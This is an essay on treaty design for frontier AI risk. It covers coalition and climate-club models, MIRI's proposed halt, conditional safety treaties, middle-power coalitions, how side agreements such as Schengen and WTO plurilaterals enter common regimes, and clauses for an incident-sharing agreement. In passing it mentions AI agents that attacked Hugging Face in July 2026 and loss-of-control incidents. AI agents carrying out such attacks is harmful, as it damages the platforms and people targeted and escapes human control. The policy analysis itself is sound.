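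So a club that exchanges reports can get stuck at four members, or grow to twenty if something pushes it past eight. Its founders could write a treaty that takes effect only when nine states have ratified it. No state would then have to spend years in a small club that brings its members little benefit, but the treaty might never take effect.

The model leaves out the large inequalities between real states. A country without a frontier developer gives up little by showing restraint, and its restraint protects nobody. Outsiders in the model also benefit passively, whereas a real AI company would try to win customers from a competitor that had slowed down. Barrett calls this kind of shift trade leakage. Leakage makes staying outside more attractive, but it also gives members a selfish reason to restrict trade with outsiders, since doing so protects their own producers.

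Benefits in the model also add up, so it doesn't describe a weakest-link problem. Suppose each state gets 20 if all twenty hold back a dangerous AI model and nothing if even one releases it. No state would then want to defect, because it would give up a net 15.5 and get nothing. But no state would want to hold back if it expected another to defect. The states need good reason to believe one another more than they need a punishment.

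A laboratory study, *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel*, compared the two situations when players didn't know how much they had to contribute in total to succeed. This uncertainty was especially harmful in the weakest-link version, where nobody could make up for one player's low contribution. Non-binding pledges made success more likely in both versions, especially the weakest-link one. This is a point in favour of voluntary AI pledges, which critics often dismiss as empty. It applies only if everyone who could release the model makes the pledge and agrees that releasing it would be a disaster, because a developer that doubts the danger sees no reason to hold back.

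### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus turned the members-only benefit into a penalty for outsiders. He proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. The tariff applies however cleanly the goods were made, because its purpose is to get the exporter's government to join.

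He tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a 15-region model of the world economy. For each, he looked for a stable coalition, meaning one in which no region or group of regions would do better by joining or leaving. Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 it took about 5%.

With a target carbon price of $100, even a 10% tariff didn't get every region to join the club. With medium tariffs, the average carbon price actually paid worldwide was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 one, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to cutting emissions so deeply.

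Nordhaus's example of the United States shows how strongly a tariff can change a country's incentive to join a club. The example assumes a carbon price of $25 and that all the other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of that gain comes from the tariffs it can charge the remaining outsiders.

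These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus wanted to amend trade law to forbid retaliation, which would need the consent of many of the countries he meant to penalise. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) dropped the assumption and let outsiders respond with tariffs. Every country still eventually joined the club, but the cut in emissions depended heavily on the founders. A club founded by the EU alone achieved about a third of the best possible cut. The EU and the United States together could get every country to accept a carbon price of $53, which cut emissions by 18.6%. With China as a third founder, the price rose to $89 and the cut to 28%, about two thirds of the best possible.

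If AI works similarly, a club without the United States and China might still attract many members, but only for mild obligations. The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because the countries that impose tariffs in both climate models gain from them, which makes their threat credible. A country that bans the best American AI model mostly hurts its own users, unless it has a good model of its own to sell them.

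The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case where trade penalties worked. It restricts trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members, and Barrett credits this threat with getting countries to join. When Russia threatened to break the rules, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and that was enough to deter it. He thinks the threat was credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to non-members. Rich countries also paid poor countries' compliance costs, which made it fairer to penalise those that still refused.

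Barrett (2008) was less hopeful about copying this elsewhere. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, he warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and he recommended splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

The same approach would suit AI. An agreement on test methods could be open to everyone, and one on incident reports could be open to those who send reports themselves. The few states with frontier developers could negotiate separately about holding back models. No agreement would have to wait for members that only another one needs. The risk is that governments sign the first two, which are easier, and consider the job done.

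### How students behaved in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people behave as the participation model predicts. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm's *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010) reports an experiment in which 500 students in Magdeburg played for money in groups of ten. In each of the ten rounds that counted, a player could put up to 100 tokens into a common pool that benefited the whole group. Each extra token cost the giver more than the last. In three of the five versions of the game, players first decided whether to join a coalition.

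When the rules made members contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole, theory predicted three members, and an average of 3.50 joined. The average contribution in these groups was 12.1 tokens, no better than the 12.3 in groups without any coalition.

Another version halved the contribution asked of members. In theory this should have doubled the coalition to six players, but an average of only 3.22 joined, and the average contribution fell to 8.5.

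In the most successful coalition, each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding on all of them. An average of 5.07 of the ten players joined, and contributions rose to 14.8 tokens. The larger a coalition became, the further its members' contributions fell below what would have been best for them as a group. When all ten players had to take part in setting the minimum, contributions reached 22.1 tokens. The published version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), also concluded that voluntary coalitions do worse than compulsory participation.

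These results suggest that watering down a text in advance may not attract more states. A weak obligation chosen by someone else did not increase participation. Players joined more readily when they could influence the obligation after seeing who else had joined. This is a reason to let new members of an AI agreement help set its rules, although the least willing member would then decide how strict they are.

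In another experiment, reported in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* (Burger and Kolstad, 2009), coalitions grew when the common good was worth more to the players, contrary to a central prediction of the theory. This gives a little more hope, because more governments might join than the model suggests if they became more frightened of AI. But students deciding individually over a few euros are a weak guide to governments, which answer to voters and industries and differ enormously in power.

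### A group without the United States and China

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but neither company has led frontier development. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London.

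A group without the two leading countries can still do all the work on test methods, and if its markets are large enough, it can get American companies to pass its tests.

A smaller group can also admit companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the American government did not. In the participation model, the members that matter are those able to exercise the restraint, and for a frontier AI model that is primarily the company. A company's signature can therefore partly make up for its government's absence. But the American government can still forbid the company to share a report, and it can change the company's incentives much more than a group of foreign governments can.

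Market access has little effect on what a developer does before it sells anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 mostly ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so a sales ban in Paris or Ottawa would have given no protection. A sales ban also can't do much about open models, because once a developer in Hangzhou or California publishes a model's weights, people in every member country can download them.

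If none of its members has a frontier developer, such a group cannot delay a dangerous capability, and its restraint protects nobody in the weakest-link case. But it can prepare for the capability, for instance by repairing software and stocking vaccines, and for some countries that may be the most useful thing to agree on.

### How long others take to catch up

Even countries with frontier developers can hold a capability back only until a developer outside their agreement reaches it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody made other countries stop, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Adding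 China would thus make the delay about four times as long, which no other single country could do.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier. This gap especially limits what an agreement among the leading closed laboratories can achieve, because after about four months anyone can run a comparable model on their own computers, and nobody else can switch it off.

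Both figures probably make restraint look slightly more futile than it is. They measure how fast followers reach the leader's level, often by using published methods or training on the leader's outputs. If the leaders stopped, the followers would still close most of the gap, but going past the leaders' level would require new work and might take longer. But engineers who leave a paused laboratory could speed up an outsider by bringing it their knowledge.

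The value of a four-month delay depends on the danger. If a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, its developer can use the time to warn the owners of the most important programs, who can fix many flaws before attackers get an equivalent tool. If the danger is that nobody knows how to control the model, four months of research are unlikely to solve the problem. A small group should therefore describe its restraint as a delay with a purpose, and decide beforehand who will do what during that time.

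### An agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a much longer delay. MIRI is a non-profit that believes superintelligent AI built with current methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, until developers can build them safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the halt everywhere.

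The draft limits the computation that goes into training a model, measured in single arithmetic operations:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. That is below the estimates for some models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide outside a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

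The proposal also bans some research, since better algorithms would let developers get around the limits on computation. People could keep using today's AI. The proposal lists its own drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, the possible leak of secrets to inspectors and some new opportunities for authoritarian governments.

Many critics ask what happens if countries outside an agreement carry on. MIRI concedes in reply that these outsiders could do great harm by hiring away researchers, hosting secret projects for members and undercutting companies that obey the rules. Monitoring them would cost each member most at the start, when the fewest members share the expense, so the early group would be even less attractive to join than the one in the participation model.

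MIRI proposes controlling AI chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and high-bandwidth memory that comes mainly from two Korean companies and one American one. If China, the United States and their close allies all took part, outsiders would find it very hard to make modern AI chips, and the ones they already had would wear out. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers, while those that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services. If an outsider still came close to superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware.

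This answer works fairly well for most of the world, because a medium-sized country would have great trouble training a frontier model if the United States and China both opposed it. It works less well if better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage, but that is a guess about discoveries nobody has made yet.

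The best objection is that the two founders may be unable to deter each other from cheating. If one cheated, the other could hardly seize the hardware of a nuclear power, so its credible punishment would be to resume its own AI development. Barrett's work suggests that such a threat can be enough between two players but may not support full cooperation among three or more, because the parties can renegotiate after a breach. This is an advantage of starting with two. But the threat deters only a government that fears the race more than it hopes to win it. The draft assumes that both governments are deeply worried about superintelligence. Their agreements so far fall well short of reflecting such worry, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their own proposal doesn't exist.

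### A treaty that stops only the models that fail

The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 would require less. Developers could continue above a set amount of computation unless the network of safety institutes ordered a pause based on audits of the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run.

A government can accept this treaty without believing that superintelligence is near, since its companies would have to stop only when there was evidence against a particular model. That should make it easier to sign than MIRI's draft. But a lighter obligation may not attract many more members by itself. In the participation model, making restraint less burdensome shrank the stable group, and halving the obligation attracted no extra students in Magdeburg. A lighter obligation does reduce the members-only benefit needed to make joining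 worthwhile. When the model's cost of restraint is 1.5, the benefit has to exceed only 0.5, compared with 3.5 before. A conditional treaty therefore goes well with a modest club good, such as access to incident reports or one audit that every member's market accepts.

Its weak point is the condition, because an auditor has to decide when a test result justifies stopping a project worth billions, and the results often don't settle that. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model is probably safe in a given respect if tests find no dangerous capability, but isn't necessarily dangerous if they find one. A model may answer hard questions about biology and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti would like tests that could convince any policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can do the work with the model's help.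 Others would reverse the burden of proof and make developers show that a model is safe.

If auditors had to prove that a model was dangerous, the pause would rarely happen, because a government whose company was ahead could dispute every ambiguous result. If developers had to prove that it was safe, the pause might happen almost every time, since nobody can yet do that for a frontier model, and the treaty would in practice become a halt. States would probably learn which kind of treaty they had signed only after the first serious dispute. They would do better to agree on a few convincing tests before the treaty takes effect, even if these covered only biological weapons and hacking at first.

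### A coalition of middle powers

Some governments don't want to wait for the United States and China. Middle powers, countries with some wealth and influence but no leading AI industry, could agree on rules first and then use their combined weight to get both to join. The states that backed September's call for control of frontier models are the closest to such a coalition so far, though they have no agreement among themselves.

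The best argument for an agreement among states that don't control the companies building frontier models is that these states have the most to gain from common rules. They bear the risks of the models, but each state alone has little influence on those risks or on the companies. Together they could offer a large market with a single set of tests, which a developer might prefer to twenty different sets. They could also pay for a joint laboratory good enough that companies wanted its approval.

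A few of them could go much further because they control parts of the chip supply, but most of these parts belong to countries that haven't joined such a group. Of the six states that certainly signed the Paris Call, only the Netherlands has a company that the whole chip industry depends on. Serious pressure would also require Taiwan and South Korea, which are not among the six and rely on the United States for their defence. Stopping the supply of new machines would work slowly, because laboratories could keep using the chips they already had.

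The strongest objection to a middle-power coalition is therefore that its threats would hurt its own members most. If the coalition banned American models, its members' companies would lose tools that their competitors could still use. If the Netherlands cut off sales of chip machines, ASML would lose much of its income, and Washington could retaliate through trade or defence. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's climate club survived retaliation, but it included at least the whole EU market and asked less of others when the big economies weren't founders.

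Such a coalition would do better to start with what it can offer. Its members could run good tests, accept one another's results, and let any company that reports its own incidents see other companies' reports. This would not stop an American or Chinese laboratory determined to go ahead, but it would give companies in both countries a reason to take part, and a tested set of rules would already exist if the two governments changed their minds. The older weapons treaties offer better evidence than any model on whether a smaller agreement delays a universal one.

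## Bringing a side agreement into the common regime

States that make a side agreement often describe it as temporary, saying that its rules will join the common regime once everyone else is ready. This has happened, but two of the best-known successes took about fifteen years each, and in both, the governments outside the side agreement were bargaining over much more than its contents.

### Four things people call merging

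Incorporation means that the common regime decides to make the content of a side agreement part of its own law. States that never signed the side agreement take part in that decision, and under a consensus rule any one of them can block it. If they agree, the regime's committees, staff and court can then apply the rules.

People also use "merging" for three other things, which need different kinds of consent:

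- In accession, outsiders join the finished treaty one at a time. The common regime decides nothing and doesn't change. The landmine treaty has grown this way.
- States can copy the text into a new treaty, as the negotiators of the UN cybercrime convention did with parts of an older European one. The old text is then only a draft. Every state has to ratify the result, including those that the old treaty already binds.
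- Members can extend the benefits to everyone without asking anyone to join. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, a group of WTO members abolished their tariffs on computers, chips and similar goods from all WTO members. To limit free riding, they made the agreement take effect only once the participants covered about 90% of world trade in these products.

*Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization* makes a similar distinction between agreements that benefit all WTO members and those that benefit only their signatories, which need the whole membership's approval. An AI group that wanted to require every country to send warnings, not only give it the right to receive them, would need one of the other three routes.

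### The Tokyo Round codes

Before the WTO began work in 1995, the common trade regime was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT. By the 1970s its members had cut most industrial tariffs, and many wanted rules on other barriers, such as subsidies and product standards. But amending GATT required acceptance by two thirds of the members, or by all of them for the core articles, and many developing countries didn't want new obligations. The negotiators of the Tokyo Round, which ended in 1979, therefore wrote nine separate agreements, mostly called codes, and let each government choose which to sign. The signatories were mainly industrialised countries.

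The GATT members declared in November 1979 that the codes would not affect the existing rights of states that stayed out, but this did not settle what the signatories owed those states. In 1980 the United States put a duty on subsidised Indian fasteners without first examining whether the imports had injured American producers, a check that the subsidies code required. India complained to the GATT, and the two governments settled the next year.

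In the Uruguay Round (1986 to 1994), negotiators rewrote five of the codes and made them part of the WTO's founding package. The five covered subsidies, anti-dumping duties, product standards, customs valuation and import licensing. Some codes changed considerably. The subsidies agreement gained a definition of a subsidy, and anti-dumping duties now lapse after five years unless a review finds that the damage would probably continue or return. Developing countries got extra time to comply, including five years for the customs rules. The WTO also replaced the codes' separate dispute procedures with one system in which the losing side can't block a ruling alone.

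Every government that joined the WTO had to accept the whole package. For many developing countries, it combined things they wanted, above all an end to quotas on their textiles, with rules on intellectual property that they had resisted. The old GATT ended a year after the WTO began, so a country that stayed out would have lost its guaranteed access to the other members' markets. The countries outside the codes did consent to them, but few could have accepted that loss.

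The other four codes stayed optional, binding only the members that accepted them. The codes on dairy products and beef ended in 1997. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2024), lists only the other two, on civil aircraft and government procurement, in Annex 4 of the WTO Agreement, which covers optional agreements of this kind.

### Schengen

In 1985, Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands agreed in the Luxembourg village of Schengen to remove checks at their shared borders. They acted outside the European Community because some members, especially Britain, did not want open borders. A second agreement in 1990 set detailed rules on visas, police cooperation and a shared database, and the first states began to apply it in 1995.

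Three articles of the 1990 convention prepared for a merger. Article 134 applied the convention's rules only as far as they were compatible with Community law. Article 140 let any Community member join, but no other state. Article 142 required the parties to agree how to replace or amend their rules if all the Community's members later made conventions on the same subject. None of these articles set a deadline.

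By 1997, thirteen of the fifteen EU members had signed the Schengen agreements. In the Treaty of Amsterdam that year, all fifteen agreed to bring the Schengen rules into EU law, and the treaty took effect in May 1999, fourteen years after the first agreement. Britain and Ireland had to consent, and did so because the rules would not bind them. They could ask to take part in some of the rules, but all thirteen signatories had to agree. Denmark, which had signed, was allowed to decide separately whether to adopt new measures. States that joined the EU later had to accept all the Schengen rules.

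When the Schengen rules became EU law, there was no official list of them. The Amsterdam protocol described them in general terms as the two agreements, the accession treaties and the decisions of the committee that ran Schengen. The EU's Council adopted a list almost three weeks later, on 20 May 1999, and assigned most of the rules a legal basis in the EU treaties. The governments could not agree on a legal basis for the shared database, so it fell under police cooperation by default. The Official Journal did not publish the rules together until September 2000.

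The opt-out also gave Britain less freedom than it had hoped. When the EU set up its border agency in 2004, Britain wanted to take part, but the other member states refused. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2007 because Britain had not accepted the border rules the agency was built on. A state that opts out of some rules can therefore lose influence over later rules that build on them.

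### The Fiscal Compact

In December 2011, during the euro crisis, Britain blocked a change to the EU treaties. In March 2012, 25 of the 27 members signed their own treaty, usually known as the Fiscal Compact. Each euro state promised to keep its budget roughly in balance and to put this rule into national law, preferably its constitution. The EU's Court of Justice could check whether each state had put the rule into law.

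The treaty needed ratification by only twelve euro states, so no single parliament could delay it, and it entered into force in January 2013. States that didn't ratify it could get no new loans from the euro area's rescue fund, which gave any government that might need one a reason to ratify.

In Article 16, the parties promised to take the necessary steps within five years, by 1 January 2018, "with the aim of incorporating the substance of this Treaty" into EU law. In December 2017 the European Commission proposed a directive to do this, but it needed the approval of every member government and the Council never adopted it. The parties probably did not break their promise, because a proposal is arguably a step. Article 16 also contains no penalty for failing.

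In April 2024 the EU reformed its budget rules, and the Commission presented the reform as bringing the substance of the compact's budget rules into EU law. The reform does adopt the compact's aims of sound public finances and national responsibility for them. But it steers governments mainly by a spending path over several years, and it omits the compact's most distinctive duty, a balanced-budget rule in national constitutions. At best, the compact was partly incorporated six years late, and it remains in force.

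### Two agreements outside the WTO's rulebook

Two groups of WTO members want to add agreements to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty. The treaty allows votes on many matters, though members usually decide by consensus out of habit. But under Article X:9, the ministerial conference may add an agreement to Annex 4 "exclusively by consensus", which rules out a vote. The General Council, in which all members sit, can act for the conference between its meetings.

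The investment facilitation agreement would require its parties to publish their investment rules and simplify their permits. Support grew from 70 members in 2017 to 128 of the WTO's 166 in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *India is opposing a China-led WTO investment deal*. The electronic commerce agreement has 67 participants.

India has led the opposition. A government statement quoted in Nandi's *India backs investment facilitation objectives; says WTO not right forum* makes clear that India does not object to making investment easier. It objects to how the agreement would enter the WTO, and three of its objections deserve a serious answer.

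The first is about mandate. WTO members once dropped investment from their agenda by consensus. In The New Indian Express article *China’s investment facilitation pact at WTO may pose systemic risks, caution experts*, former UN trade official Rajan Sudesh Ratna asks how a group can now bring it back without a new decision by ministers. If it can, members' refusal of a topic is never final, and they may have to defend it at every conference.

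India also fears later changes. Jayant Dasgupta points out in the same article that the parties to an Annex 4 agreement can amend it by themselves. Once the other members had approved a much milder text, the parties could add a right for foreign companies to sue governments. He is right about the law, because Article X:10 leaves amendments to each agreement's own rules.

Separate deals can also weaken poor countries' bargaining power. A poor country has little to offer in trade talks except its consent to what richer countries want. In a package deal, it can withhold that consent until it gets something on farm subsidies. It loses this leverage if the others can conclude agreements on their preferred subjects without it. According to the Delhi think tank GTRI, quoted by Nandi, India warns that such deals could create a two-tier WTO dominated by large economies.

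Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal make the case for the WTO investment facilitation agreement in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (St. Martin News Network). They say that 94 of its 131 backers are developing countries, that it leaves out market access, investment protection and lawsuits by investors, and that India has already made many of the same reforms at home. They add that the agreement would bind only its parties and that any member could join. At the General Council in March, the EU (2026) also argued that Article X:9 gives the parties a right to seek a decision.

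These replies deal well with the agreement's content, but less well with the procedural objections. The support of so many developing countries also makes it hard to call this one a rich countries' project. However, the right to seek a decision doesn't guarantee one, and a mild first text doesn't limit later amendments. The parties could address the fear of such amendments by requiring, in the agreement, the consent of all WTO members for certain subjects, such as investor lawsuits. The bargaining problem is harder to fix because it comes from the method itself. Other governments feel it too. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group had nothing positive to offer on plurilateral agreements, although two thirds of its members are in the investment agreement.

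*Open Plurilateral Agreements* argues that many regulatory problems don't need every WTO member or a package deal, so small-group cooperation is more than a second-best choice for when consensus fails. That is a good reason to let small groups cooperate, but it does little to show why outsiders should accept the resulting agreement into the common rulebook.

### What the WTO decided in 2026

The ministerial conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 29 March. Türkiye's minister lifted his country's objection to the investment agreement in the opening session, leaving only India opposed, according to the sustainable development institute IISD. South Africa had also dropped its opposition. The New Indian Express counted 39 other opponents, but this is close to the number of members that hadn't joined the agreement. The Indian minister, Piyush Goyal, said his country had shown "the courage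 to stand alone", according to Business Standard's *India opposes China-led investment pact's inclusion in WTO framework* (2026). Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that the conference ended without a ministerial declaration or results on WTO reform or farming. In a press release that the EU-Africa Chamber republished, the investment group's coordinators promised to keep exploring "practical pathways" for putting their agreement into effect.

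Because WTO members had already blocked the electronic commerce group's agreement twice, 66 participants chose on 28 March to bring it into force among themselves while still seeking to add it to the WTO's rules, according to CNA's *WTO members bypass opposition to introduce world's first baseline digital trade rules*. The participants, which do not include the United States, account for about 70% of world trade.

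This soon caused a different argument, because the group wanted the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to act as depositary, the official who receives ratifications, and the WTO's staff to support the agreement, including in disputes. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long General Council debate in July. Pakistan had no problem with the agreement's substance, but objected that nobody had consulted the members about using their institution. Even governments that normally like plurilateral agreements wanted clarity, and the United States insisted that this one "is not a WTO agreement". Okonjo-Iweala replied that international law allowed her to act as depositary and that no WTO rule prevented it. In October the United States again denied that she had the authority, and the EU defended her, according to Trade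 β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026) reports that the October meeting produced no concrete decisions.

India has shifted its position slightly. On 16 September it circulated guiding principles for safeguards that should apply before any plurilateral agreement enters the WTO. Days earlier, it had joined the other BRICS countries in recognising the importance of finding "appropriate pathways" for such agreements. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether India has really softened its position, and raises the question of whether it would accept safeguards before members had agreed on a full reform package. Members discussed India's paper in October along with proposals from China and Britain, according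 to the WTO (2026), which expected another session on reform on 9 December. By late October neither agreement had entered Annex 4.

### What separated success from failure

| Side agreement | Already in it | Consent needed | Wider negotiation at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Round codes | Mainly industrialised countries | Every state joining the WTO | Founding of the WTO | Five of nine entered after 15 years |
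| Schengen | 13 of 15 EU members | All 15 | Treaty of Amsterdam | Entered after 14 years, with opt-outs |
| Fiscal Compact | 25 of 27 EU members at signing | Every member, for the 2017 directive | None in 2017; budget reform in 2024 | Partly entered after 12 years |
| Investment facilitation | About 130 of 166 WTO members | All 166 | None concluded | Blocked |
| Electronic commerce | 67 of 166 WTO members | All 166 | None concluded | Blocked; participants go ahead alone |

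The table offers little evidence that the remaining states give in once enough others have joined a side agreement, as supporters of these agreements usually expect. The codes entered the common regime with a much smaller share of the membership signed on than the investment agreement has now. Under a consensus rule, one determined state can block an agreement that 130 others support.

A wider negotiation seems to help more. Governments that didn't care for the codes or for Schengen wanted other parts of the package, and the Fiscal Compact made progress only when the EU was rewriting its budget rules anyway. With these three cases behind it, a wider negotiation is the best supported of the possible conditions. It isn't necessary, though, since the EU took over most of the Prüm treaty on police data by a separate decision. A package also makes the side agreement's supporters wait until all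 the other subjects are ready.

Two other conditions rest on one case each. The Tokyo Round codes show that outsiders accept a text when staying out would mean losing their place in the whole regime. Schengen shows that a permanent opt-out can win the consent of a state that dislikes the content. The WTO dispute also shows a limit to opt-outs, which satisfy a government that doesn't want to be bound but not one that objects to how the rules were added. India objects to adding the investment agreement to Annex 4 even though it would be free not to join.

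The conclusion that a deadline doesn't help also rests on one case, the Fiscal Compact, which may be an unfair test because its Article 16 was so weakly worded.

Each of the five agreements had an existing common regime to enter, with its own members, staff and procedure for changing its law. AI has no common regime yet, and none of the five shows how to merge a side agreement into one that doesn't exist.

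### Where an incident-sharing agreement could go

Suppose twelve states agree to report loss-of-control incidents to one another within 72 hours. No UN body could incorporate their agreement today, since neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can create duties for governments. The Panel could still use summaries of the reports, which would help everyone but leave governments' obligations unchanged.

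The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest existing treaty. Its parties could negotiate a protocol that adds a deadline and a definition to its vague duty to exchange information. The convention could suit a European agreement with a few partners, but hardly a worldwide one, because it exempts defence and lets its parties veto new members from outside Europe.

Another possibility is an older UN agency such as the International Telecommunication Union, which has almost every country as a member and can revise its own binding regulations. But when it revised them in 2012, the United States and many other governments refused to sign, partly because they feared more state control of the internet. They would probably object even more to giving the agency authority over AI.

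The remaining route is a new treaty that copies the text already tested in the side agreement. This can happen quickly, as it did in nuclear safety. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what states should tell each other after a release of radioactive material across borders. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments used these guidelines to draft a binding convention on early notification, which saved them much of the work. They adopted the convention in September, and it was in force by the end of October.

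The comparison makes the prospects for AI look better than they are. An agency already existed to receive the nuclear reports, and a radioactive cloud crossing Europe had convinced governments that they needed the information. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to appeals and voluntary pledges, but no treaty duty to report. An AI side agreement might therefore wait a long time for an event that prompts a merger, or it might take a very harmful one. Its members should sign it only if they would want it even without a merger.

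### Clauses for joining and amendment

Until a common regime exists, such an agreement can grow only by admitting new members, so the clause on joining matters most at first. It should list conditions that an applicant can meet without relying on the goodwill of others. For example, a state could be required to name a contact point available day and night, protect confidential reports by law and send reports of its own. If each member could veto an application, the group would repeat the Council of Europe convention's problem, and outsiders could fairly call it a closed club. It would be safer to let members decide by a two-thirds vote whether an applicant meets the conditions.

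Under open access, a government could join to collect unrepaired flaws for its own hackers. To reduce this risk, members could give newcomers urgent warnings at once but share technical details only after a year of reliable reporting. Some states will call this trial year unfair, but it is easier to defend if it applies equally to every newcomer. Members should also be able to suspend a member that misuses a report.

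The amendment clause has to allow quick changes without alarming outsiders. An annex could hold the reporting form and the list of incident types, and a majority of members could update it within weeks. New duties would need ratification. To address the fear that India raised at the WTO, the agreement should also list subjects that its members can't add without the common body's approval once the agreement is part of a common regime. These subjects should include limits on computing power and export bans, because a state might approve a warning system without wanting either.

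The members should publish a complete text of their rules, including committee decisions, and update it whenever the rules change. For Schengen, the Council had to compile this text after the merger, when governments had already ratified the result.

### Clauses for expiry and transfer

An expiry date works better if the members alone decide on renewal. If the agreement instead expired after, say, five years unless the UN had taken it over, that would put pressure on the members, but opponents could end the agreement just by blocking the merger until the deadline. The members could let the agreement lapse after five years unless two thirds vote to continue. Before the vote, they could publish an assessment of how many reports arrived late and whether any of them prevented harm. The duty to keep old reports confidential has to outlast the agreement, or companies will stop sending candid reports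 as the expiry date approaches.

A transfer clause can't name the receiving body, because nobody knows what it will be. It can describe the body by what it must be able to do:

> If a body open to all UN member states adopts a duty to report the incidents listed in the annex, and can protect confidential reports, the parties shall meet within six months. They shall decide by a two-thirds majority which of their duties the new rule replaces. The other duties continue among the parties as far as the new rule allows.

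The two-thirds vote prevents a single member with privileged access from keeping the agreement separate. The last sentence matters if the worldwide rule is weaker, for instance if it allows 30 days for a report that the members have promised within 72 hours. Without that sentence, joining the common regime could leave everyone with less warning than before. The members would still have to make sure the new treaty lets some of its parties follow stricter rules among themselves, which is much easier to negotiate before they sign.

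The clause should require members to meet and vote by a set date, because almost nothing would count as breaking a promise to work towards incorporation. It still can't oblige outsiders to accept anything. Members shouldn't assume they may use the UN's staff or name in the meantime. The dispute over the WTO's director-general suggests they should ask the wider membership first, or pay for a small secretariat of their own.

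Reports submitted before the merger need separate treatment, because a company that described a flaw to twelve governments has not agreed to share it with 193, some of which may be hostile to the company. The agreement could allow statistics and reports of repaired flaws to be transferred automatically, and require the sender's consent for everything else.

A UN body could not take over a contract between companies as if it were a treaty. Governments would have to write the contract's duties into law, or agree to a treaty that requires them to pass such laws. Each reporting duty in the contract should end once a law imposes it, but the companies should remain free to warn one another sooner than the law requires.

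## Treaties that stay outside the common process

Some side agreements never enter the common regime. Supporters often say such a treaty still brings a universal one closer, while opponents say it makes one less likely.

Supporters and opponents of treaties outside the common process disagree mainly about how other governments will react. Supporters expect outsiders to follow once the treaty has shown that its rules work, lowered the cost of complying and made the banned conduct look disreputable. Opponents expect the keenest governments to stop pushing for common talks once they have a treaty of their own. Outsiders would then face finished rules they didn't help write, and states would settle into separate camps.

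Nobody can observe how the common talks would have gone without the side treaty, so no single case can settle what effect such treaties have on them. Researchers can still check what happened in those talks afterwards and what the non-members did.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its rules on mines but couldn't agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign one in Ottawa by the end of 1997. Austria supplied a draft, and negotiators finished the text in Oslo in under three weeks, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. It got neither and didn't sign.

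Ten years later the same thing happened with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The convention's review conference of November 2006 failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, so Norway started its own talks. Governments adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

| | Landmine treaty, 1997 | Cluster munition treaty, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 | About 110 |
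| Major absentees | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | The same six, plus Brazil, Ukraine, Poland and Finland |
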